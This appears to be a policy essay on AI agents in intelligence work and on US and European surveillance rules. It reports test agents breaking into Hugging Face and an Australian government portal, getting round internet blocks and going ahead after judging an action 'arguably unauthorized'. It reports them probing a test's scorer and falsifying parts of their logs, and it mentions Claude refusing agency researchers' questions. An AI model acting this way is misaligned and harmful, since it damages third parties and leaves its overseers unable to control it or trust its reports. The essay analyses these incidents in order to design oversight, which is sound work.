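At the hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that the response "was not good enough". He promised immediate notification in future, a review of tests going back to November 2025 and more monitoring during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Altman had declined to appear. Kwon accepted responsibility on behalf of the company, but stricter accountability would also mean identifying who decided what the agent could reach in June and who decided in August to delay notifying Australia.

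### What Australia did next

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. One recommendation is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has not yet said how long companies will have to report, but it expects to give those that report on time some protection from penalties.

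A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have a limited effect. If OpenAI had had to report within three days of its 12 August record, Australia would have learned of the intrusion after 57 days instead of 83. Shortening the 54 days before that record would require developers to monitor their agents more closely and governments to monitor their own portals.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would apply if a company developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions, which is useful when no person intended the intrusion. But the suggested wording covers the model's developer, so it would not obviously apply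 to an intelligence service that deployed the agent.

OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

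### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its agents were supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code.

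OpenAI staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the tests two days later, while the leaders handling the response still didn't understand the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised these events as a failure to act on several warnings.

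These employees were on the loop. Some saw the right evidence, but they didn't recognise what it meant, or it didn't reach the people deciding whether to continue. An intelligence service could make the same mistake if its technicians notice odd network traffic but only the operations officer knows which networks are off limits.

Hugging Face also recognised the attack before OpenAI did. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face to have some exposed credentials cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

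Outsiders discovered that OpenAI's agents had also written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

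### Working out why they did it

Investigators rarely have a written record of an intruder's reasoning, but in this case METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step reasoning, along with the agents' messages to each other.

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and submit a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

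Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut that produced the hidden data for any task. But they had read a public description of the test and inferred that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the data. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never included the check the agents were trying to evade, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

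The explanation changed as investigators learned more. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's August account still called looking up solutions online a primary driver, but METR thought that understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. Both motives may have been present among the 700 agents. None of these accounts suggests that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face, and one of its employees told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Establishing even this much took more than six weeks and required the attacker's cooperation.

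METR's evidence also had flaws. OpenAI set the period under review, and the three researchers spent only six days on its premises. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. The same risk applies to the logs that would help investigators in many of the earlier cases. A service that relies on logs to explain an agent's behaviour has to store them where the agent can't change them.

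One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking a third party was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then added that it might still achieve the goal. Another paused before running unauthorised code, and a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents had developed what looked like an approval procedure, but no person was part of it. A log entry marked "approved" is therefore of little use unless it identifies the human who gave the approval.

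### When the test itself is wrong

On 30 July, after reviewing its own tests, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

When people misconfigure a test, an agent can enter a real network while doing roughly what they asked. For example, an intelligence service might build a copy of a foreign railway's network and have an agent practise breaking into it. If an engineer mistakenly leaves the copy connected to the real network, the agent could break into that too, carrying out an operation nobody approved. The service could at least identify who made the connection and who was supposed to check it. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents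 get past controls that engineers had set up, as they did at OpenAI.

At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". This is a better standard than OpenAI met. But those days would count only from when Anthropic found the breach, and its July disclosure covered tests run more than three months earlier.

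### A goal does not set the limits of collection

The Medicare agent's task was to find out about medical spending. The published accounts don't suggest that anyone asked it to enter a restricted system, but the task also gave it no reason to stop when it was refused access. An intelligence officer could make the same omission in a one-line instruction. Suppose she tells an agent that normally reads public sources to find out when a missile unit will leave its base. The railway's public timetable doesn't list military trains. The agent requests freight bookings from the railway's website and is refused, so it enters the booking system and reports the correct date.

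The analyst asked only for a date, and the agent gave her the right one. But it took the date from a file on a foreign network, so the service has now broken into that network with a tool that its lawyers approved for reading websites. If the agent doesn't cite the file, the analyst may assume that the date came from a newspaper. She may also pass it to an ally or mention it in an unclassified briefing, and so reveal an intrusion that she doesn't know about.

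An intelligence service couldn't rely only on limits written into an agent's orders, since the Hugging Face agents carried on after noting that the attack was probably out of scope. It would also have to enforce the limits outside the agent, for example by blocking connections to any system that an officer hasn't approved. OpenAI had blocked internet access too, but the agents found a way around the block. OpenAI's technical report therefore recommends several independent controls, so that one failure doesn't disable the rest.

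Two simpler measures address the situation in which the agents went wrong. First, the software could stop and ask an officer whenever a system denies it access. In the Medicare case, a person would then have decided what to do next. Second, the service should count an answer such as "The timetable doesn't show this, and I have no permission to look further" as a good result. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. A service that rates its agents only by how many questions they answer will encourage the same persistence.

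### What the other government sees

A government that discovers an intruder can see which files it opened, but not whether anyone ordered it to. Suppose that, a week before a summit, a rival government finds an AI agent in its railway's booking system and sees that it has searched specifically for military trains. The government will reasonably conclude that someone in a foreign intelligence service wanted to know when its missiles would move and was willing to break in to find out. It would be right that someone wanted the information, but wrong that this person was willing to break in to get it.

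The rival might ask for an explanation before the service knows that anything has happened. For up to 54 days after the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI could honestly have denied knowing about it. A minister who denies an intrusion on day 10 and has to admit it on day 60 will look like a liar, even if he was sincere both times. He would do better to say that he knows of no such operation and has ordered a check.

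Even a prompt and truthful explanation from a government may not help much. A guilty government would also say "Our software did this by itself", and since 2026 it can point to real precedents. OpenAI supported its account by giving outside researchers over a thousand transcripts. An intelligence service could hardly give a rival similar transcripts, since they would show what it was looking for and how it works. The rival might also suspect the service of forging them. The state would probably still be legally responsible, so the explanation would mainly help calm the other side.

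Australia and OpenAI had almost ideal conditions for avoiding a misunderstanding. The company volunteered the information, the government was keen to work with American AI firms, and the files were mundane. It still took over three months for the prime minister's office to learn what had happened, whereas two hostile states in a crisis might have only a few hours to clear up a similar incident.

### These were tests, with safeguards reduced

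Supporters of autonomous agents can object that these incidents are weak evidence of how systems behave in normal use. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its released products. OpenAI had removed these to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. The agent in the Medicare case also lacked the usual safeguards.

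This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot, but it is less reassuring about espionage. An intelligence service that wants to break into networks can't use a model that refuses to do so, so it would have to remove or weaken some of the same safeguards. It could add its own, such as a list of permitted targets, but it would have to test whether they still work under pressure. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert in June.

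The objection is stronger against the Hugging Face case than against the Medicare case. OpenAI had told the Hugging Face agents to exploit software, given some of them impossible tasks, and let them work on those tasks for a long time. Attacking a real target instead of a practice one was a fairly small step from there. The Medicare agent was working on an ordinary research question, much like those open-source analysts ask every day.

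Another possible defence is that such intrusions are rare. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review of billions of runs, but it is unclear how many similar cases the review found or how many of the runs gave an agent any opportunity to break in. If agents made one intrusion that nobody ordered in every million tasks, a service that runs 1,000 tasks a day would have about a 31% chance of at least one in a year. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on which systems the agent can reach. The service may only have to apologise if the agent enters a statistics portal, but it could not count on the same outcome if the agent entered a nuclear command network.

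## When a machine's reading of data counts as collection

An AI agent that breaks into a railway's booking system has obtained something its service did not have. Whether a model that searches files the service already holds is only doing analysis depends on when the law treats those files as collected, and lawyers have put that moment at different points. This matters because many protections against surveillance, such as limits on how long a service may keep someone's messages, apply only once it has "collected" them.

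### The 1982 rule and the 2016 manual

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, contains several intelligence agencies, including the NSA. For more than 30 years, the department's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982) set out how these agencies could handle information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents.

Under that rule, information counted as collected only when an intelligence employee had received it "for use" in his official duties. Electronic data also had to be "processed into intelligible form". The Intercept (2014) quoted an intelligence handbook that summed up the definition for staff as "gathering, plus" some act showing an intention to use or keep the information. An agency could therefore store a huge number of intercepted messages without having collected any of them in the legal sense.

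The Pentagon replaced this definition in 2016 with a new manual, DoDM 5240.01. According to an announcement on U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's website, information now counts as collected "when it is received" by a defence intelligence component. C4ISRNET's *4 major changes coming to DoD intel policy* (2016) reports that a Pentagon official named Mahar acknowledged that the old wording had let agencies hold information indefinitely as long as nobody analysed it. Under the new wording, the "stopwatch clicks" on retention as soon as the data enters the repository.

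The change did not immediately apply everywhere. A Department of Defense fact sheet (2016) stated that separate rules for signals intelligence remained in effect, including a 2011 NSA directive. That directive defined collection as intentionally tasking or selecting identified communications for further processing, so "collection" could still have a narrower meaning at the NSA, the agency that intercepts the most communications.

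### A million messages and ten results

Suppose an agency has stored a million intercepted messages, some of them written by Americans. A model reads them all and shows an analyst ten. The 1982 rule gives two possible answers, depending on who or what has to find the data intelligible:

| | 1982 rule, if a person must be able to read the data | 1982 rule, if processing for a machine is enough | 2016 manual |
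|---|---|---|---|
| **Messages collected** | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Moment of collection** | When the analyst receives them | When software prepares them for the model | When they arrive |
| **Start of the time limit for the other 999,990** | Not until someone receives them for use | When software prepares them for the model | When they arrive |

In 1982 the difference between the first two columns hardly mattered, because a recorded signal was of little use until someone turned it into text or speech that a person could understand. A language model turns text into lists of numbers that nobody can read, but it can use them to infer who is ill or planning to change jobs. If only the ten messages count as collected, the agency officially collects less as its filter improves, even though the model still examines every message.

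The second reading is more natural if the agency had already decoded the messages into plain text. But a lawyer who preferred the first reading could point out that no employee had received the other 999,990 messages for use. The rule's drafters had no reason to choose between these readings.

The 2016 manual avoids the problem by counting all data as collected when it arrives, so nothing the agency does with it afterwards counts as collection. Suppose the agency used to search the million messages for the word "launcher" and read the 200 that contained it. It now uses a model to describe the health, politics and friendships of all 50,000 people who wrote the million messages. The agency learns far more about these people, but it has received no new messages. Other rules still apply, including limits on retention and access, but a limit on how long an agency may keep a message does not restrict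 what software can infer from it in the meantime.

Time limits are also harder to enforce. An agency that has to delete messages after five years may still have the model's summaries and the lists of numbers used for searching. A summary stating that a man's brother works at a missile base reveals the same fact as the original message. To make the time limit effective, the agency should delete the summaries and lists along with the messages, or subject each one to its rules for keeping information permanently.

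The 2016 manual does not treat online information as collected if an employee views it without copying, saving or using it. This rule is harder to apply to AI agents that browse the web, because an agent usually has to copy a page into its working memory to read it. A careful service will log what the agent read. The log helps investigators find out what went wrong, but it also stores information about strangers that a human reader would have glanced at and forgotten. A service could compromise by recording every address the agent visited and keeping the full text only of the pages it used.

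### Four stages in Big Brother Watch

European human rights law applies whether or not an activity is called "collection". In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, campaign groups and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications, having learned of its extent from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided the case in May 2021.

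The court considered when interception interferes with the right to private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. It described bulk interception as a process with four stages:

1. The service intercepts communications, along with data about them such as who contacted whom, and initially retains them.
2. It applies selectors, which are search terms such as an email address, to what it has retained. This stage is mostly automated.
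3. Analysts examine the material that the selectors picked out.
4. The service keeps the results and uses them, for example in a report or by sharing them with another country.

Article 8 applies at all four stages, and the interference becomes more serious as the process continues. The court did not consider intercepting messages and immediately discarding them a particularly significant interference. The need for safeguards is greatest near the end, when the service analyses information about a particular person or an analyst reads what someone wrote.

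Automated sifting falls in the second stage, so it interferes with privacy even if no person ever reads the message. A government can't defend itself by arguing that only a computer processed the other 999,990 messages. The court also held that it doesn't matter whether stored material is coded so that only a computer can interpret it. That is close to the opposite of the 1982 American rule, under which whether an agency had collected electronic data depended on the data's form.

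A language model does not fit neatly into the second stage, however, because it can also do much of the analyst's work. A selector finds every message to or from one address, and an analyst then works out what the messages mean. A language model can read a million messages and report that one writer seems to be in debt, drinks heavily and has access to a ministry. The court's concern at the later stages included the analysis of information about a particular person, so there is a good case for applying the strictest safeguards as soon as the software produces such a profile. If they applied only once an analyst opened the profile, the service could keep thousands of profiles ready under weaker rules.

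The court found that Britain had violated Article 8, though it did not ban bulk interception. A government minister had authorised the interception, but someone independent of the executive should have done so. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and staff did not need prior internal approval to use a selector linked to an identifiable person. Britain had replaced the law by the time of the ruling, and judicial commissioners now review its bulk warrants.

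The last two of these safeguards assume that someone can list the selectors. An analyst might instead ask a model to "find messages suggesting that the missile unit is about to leave". This instruction names nobody, but the model may pick out a railway clerk and all his relatives. A supervisor could approve the instruction in advance, as he would an email address, but he would know much less about what he was approving. An email address returns the same messages whichever program runs the search, while a new version of the model may interpret the instruction differently and return other people's messages. To make the approval meaningful, the service could test the instruction on a sample and show the supervisor whose messages it returns. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

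The judgment binds only Britain, although it guides how courts in the other countries that have joined the convention interpret it. The United States has not joined, so American agencies can ignore the judgment. The case also concerned interception, and a service may be able to learn many of the same things without it.

### Buying what a service would need authority to collect

Data brokers are companies that gather and sell personal information. Much of it comes from phone apps that record their users' locations, partly so that advertisers can reach them. Intelligence agencies also buy some of this data.

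In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the decision required a warrant for location data it bought. Its reasoning has some force, because the government compels a phone company to hand over records but a broker sells them willingly, though both sets of records reveal much the same thing about a person's movements.

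The Department of Defense's 2016 manual treats an agency's purchase of data as collection, since the agency receives the data. But it counts information as publicly available if any member of the public could get it by subscription or purchase, which makes collecting it easier to justify. The department listed this updated definition of "publicly available information" among the manual's main changes, along with the new definition of collection.

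Brokers often sell location data without names, but analysis can restore the names. A phone that is at one house at night and at one ministry during the day probably belongs to an official who lives in that house, and a property register may give the official's name. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. An agency may have bought three files that each looked fairly harmless, and the sensitive fact appears only when software combines them.

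This could be very useful for tracking the missile unit. Suppose a broker's data includes 60 phones that spend most nights in the housing beside the base. On Tuesday night, 45 of them are at a railway yard 30 kilometres away. The analyst has good evidence that the unit is moving, and the service has not redirected a satellite, contacted a source or entered a network. The rival is unlikely to notice the purchase, but it can still protect itself by making the crews leave their phones at home, which would make it look as if the unit had stayed.

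The same search works on Americans. By changing the location, an agency could list the phones that were at a protest, a mosque or a clinic, and then find out where each one spends the night. Until recently, the work involved limited such searches. If an analyst needs an hour to trace one phone's owner and describe his habits, 10,000 phones take 10,000 hours, or about five people's work for a year, so an agency would trace only people it had a strong reason to investigate. If software can do the work overnight, the agency no longer has to choose whom to trace, although the law on buying the data hasn't changed.

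### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic, which was supplying the Pentagon with Claude, made much the same argument in a dispute that began in autumn 2025. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms already permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so Anthropic was not objecting to intelligence work in general. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while they were discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which ruled out mass surveillance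 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the surveillance limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". That is an argument about what the law should be, on which a software company has no special authority. The company also feared that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This concerns how a product behaves, which its manufacturer is well placed to judge. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case did obtain more than its task required, although it was working without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was also technical, as it did not think Claude reliable enough when a mistake could kill someone.

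Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it could not see the department's instructions to Claude or block a forbidden use. The government's version of the model recorded a risk score for each instruction, but Anthropic could not access the scores. If an agency had used Claude to profile 10,000 Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a journalist or a whistleblower. The restriction offered little protection against a dishonest official, though it could make an honest one stop and consult a lawyer.

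In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions or designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as essential and the second treats it as a danger to national security.

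Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, under two laws. But negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, the Pentagon's lead negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

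### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. It won the first case in August and lost the second in September:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Law behind the designation** | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
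| **Whose conduct can create the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Whether hostile intent is necessary** | Yes | No |
| **Why the government acted, according to the court** | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands |

The rulings are compatible on most points because the laws differ. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, or that the first law requires one. The dissenting judge thought the second law requires one too. But the courts disagreed about why the government had acted, which determines whether it violated the company's freedom of speech.

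The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. According to Steptoe, the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would break its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to a general commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The claim about the military operation was a comment by an unnamed executive to a software supplier. No one disputed that Amodei had then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

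The government at first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but dropped this argument after the company showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government was still concerned about how Anthropic trains its models and about future versions, and the appeals court considered that sufficient. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to any large language model, including the competitors the Pentagon would use in Claude's place. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

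The president's order and the first designation are blocked, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they have to remove the company's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once", so businesses that rely on Claude still face a serious risk.

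Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the court is willing to overrule its own panels.

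The lawsuits were about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither court had to decide whether an agency needs new authority before using a model to analyse data it already holds. Even a final victory for Anthropic would not change surveillance law.

### Whether a supplier should set the limit

The Pentagon's main argument is democratic, since voters choose the president and Congress passes the laws, but nobody elected Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If every supplier added its own rules, an intelligence agency might have to follow one surveillance policy when it used Claude and another when it used a competitor's model. Welcoming such rules only when one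 agrees with the company would also be odd, because another supplier could just as easily forbid the use of its model to investigate the government's allies.

Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not supply an essential system and keep control over lawful military uses of it.

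The Pentagon could have avoided Anthropic's limits by buying from someone else. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The democratic argument is a good reason for the government to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker reason to cut the company off from other customers. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company made a similar point in its request for a rehearing, warning that American businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

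The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives the executive more freedom than it might seem to. The Pentagon, not Congress, issued the 1982 definition of "collected", with the attorney general's approval. By the Pentagon's own official's account, that definition allowed agencies to keep unanalysed data indefinitely, which was lawful until the Pentagon changed the definition. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore also agrees to the government's future interpretations of the law, some of which may be secret.

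Anthropic's alternative has a similar weakness, because "mass surveillance of Americans" also needs interpreting. Suppose Americans wrote 30,000 of the million stored messages, and Claude reads all million to find ten about a foreign missile unit. An agency lawyer could argue that this is foreign intelligence, since nobody was looking for Americans. A privacy lawyer could reply that a machine has read 30,000 messages from Americans without a warrant. The *Big Brother Watch* judgment would support the privacy lawyer on the point that the reading interferes with those Americans' privacy, but it wouldn't settle whether the contract forbids it.

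Congress would be better placed to resolve this than a contract or an executive document such as NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that sets terms for AI vendors. A law could bind every agency, even when it changed its model or supplier. It could also regulate a later step without changing the definition of collection, for instance by requiring independent approval before software compiles a profile of an identifiable American from stored or purchased data. The search for the missile unit could then proceed without approval as long as the software kept nothing about the Americans whose messages it scanned. An analyst who asked the same model which of those Americans had criticised the war would need approval before it began reading.

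## Who answers under United States rules

The president and the agencies write most of the American rules on AI in intelligence work, so a new administration can replace them without a vote in Congress. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum, NSM-25, with a framework of detailed rules. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, which applies to all 18 American intelligence organisations. President Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 in June 2026, but the published text of Directive 505 still relies on Biden's framework.

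Two mistakes about the missile unit can show who is responsible under these rules. In the bad draft, an AI assistant counts one lorry driver's story as three sources and writes that the unit is "likely" to leave, and an analyst approves the text. In the break-in, an officer asks an AI agent for the unit's departure date, and the agent gets into a railway's booking system after the railway's website rejects its request.

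### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), told agencies to manage the risks of relying on AI to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" their decisions and actions. This wording covers both an assistant that informs analysts and an agent that executes collection autonomously. The memorandum also named automation bias as a risk that staff training might not adequately address.

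The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the detailed rules. It prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as high-impact. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks, for example to national security, international norms or privacy. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. It also had to train the operators, guard against over-reliance and establish which people were accountable.

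Two of these rules concerned reports that AI writes alone. Agencies could not intentionally issue a report or analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. Using AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished analysis also counted as a high-impact use. An agency could therefore send the president a report that no person had checked, if it labelled the report and followed the required precautions. The framework was still in force when the CIA announced its AI-generated report in April 2026. If nobody at the CIA contributed to that report, its readers should have seen a warning, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

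The word "solely" limits both rules. If an analyst rewrites two sentences of a machine's draft, her agency can argue that the report no longer rests solely on AI. The reader then gets no warning, even though the machine produced almost all of the reasoning. The bad draft might also escape the rules because a person approved it.

Neither list mentioned intelligence collection by name. The closest item, on the high-impact list, covered malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight in ways that could have unintended effects, spread or damage critical infrastructure. An agent that a service builds to break into networks could well meet that description, but the agent in the break-in would not, because the service had approved it for reading websites.

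Agencies applied the general definition to each "existing or planned use", and the planned use here was looking up timetables. A reviewer who considered only that plan would have had no reason to call it high-impact, even though the break-in to a foreign railway's network could create a risk to international norms and so might seem to fall under the definition. To catch that risk, reviewers would have to consider what an agent can do as well as what its owner wants from it.

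Even for high-impact systems, the framework required only "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of the AI's decisions and actions. A person on the loop could meet that requirement. The framework required a human in the loop only for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" may extend this rule to intelligence. If the missile unit carries nuclear warheads, the president could act on a warning that it is leaving its base.

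### Directive 505 and the analyst

Under Directive 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), intelligence staff who use AI "remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes that come from insights they gained with it. They must also be able to review, challenge and reject the AI's recommendations and findings when appropriate.

These rules work fairly well for the bad draft. The analyst is accountable because she approved text she could have rejected. Her agency's chief AI officer must set up a process for determining who is accountable when AI output turns out to be inaccurate. The agency must also audit its systems, register every model and, as far as practicable, keep its data traceable from input to output. An investigator could then trace the draft back to the three passages about the fuel delivery, but would have to read them to notice that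 they all came from one lorry driver.

The directive does less to give the analyst a fair chance of catching the mistake. It sets no minimum review time and no limit on the number of drafts she reviews, and she remains accountable however many her manager assigns. An investigator should therefore ask who set her workload, as he would ask who lowered the threshold on a list of targets.

Directive 505 also has a broader labelling rule than the framework. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for instance with a watermark:

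| How the report was made | Warning under the 2024 framework | Notice under Directive 505 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrote it and no person contributed** | Required | Required, unless an exception applies |
| **AI drafted it and an analyst changed two sentences** | Arguably not required | Required, unless an exception applies |
| **An analyst wrote it and AI corrected the spelling** | Not required | Probably not required |

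The exceptions cover operational needs, security, and the protection of sources and methods. They are reasonable in principle, because a label could reveal to an ally, or to a spy in the ally's ministry, that an agency can process a certain kind of signal automatically. But the most sensitive reports are the most likely to qualify for an exception, and they often go to the people with the most power to act on a mistake. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping the label in a separate file that only the recipient's security staff can open.

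Most of the directive doesn't apply to AI that anyone can use free of charge, as long as the agency hasn't modified it and uses it lawfully on the same terms as the public. An analyst who asks a free chatbot to explain how railways move heavy vehicles is covered by the rules on managing risk, but not by those on audits and labels. She would still be responsible for her assessment under the ordinary analytic standards, but her reader might never learn that part of it came from a chatbot.

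### Rejecting an action that has already happened

The directive's definition of AI includes systems that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so it covers the agent in the break-in as well. But its safeguards are poorly suited to the agent. The officer can reject the departure date the agent reports, but she can't reject the intrusion, because the agent carried it out without proposing it first. A satellite that chooses its own photographs raises the same problem. An analyst can reject the software's count of launchers, but by then the satellite has already flown over the shipyard it dropped from the schedule without photographing it.

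The clause on responsibility has a similar problem. It covers outcomes "derived from insights gleaned using AI", but the agent broke in before it had given the officer any insight. A lawyer could read "outcomes" broadly and hold her responsible anyway. The directive also makes staff accountable for using each system appropriately, but she did nothing wrong by that test, because she used a website-reading tool to ask a question about a timetable.

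The official who approved the tool is a better candidate. Directive 505 requires each agency to have a process for deciding whether a system is suitable for a particular use. The record of that decision should show what the official knew about how the agent behaves when a website refuses it access. If nobody tested this, it would be fair to ask the official why. If tests showed the agent forcing its way in, the official's responsibility would be much clearer.

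The directive does not require a person to approve an AI system's next action. Staff must get their chief AI officer's approval before using malicious techniques against the agency's own AI, for example in a test, but the directive has no matching rule for an agency's AI attacking someone else's network.

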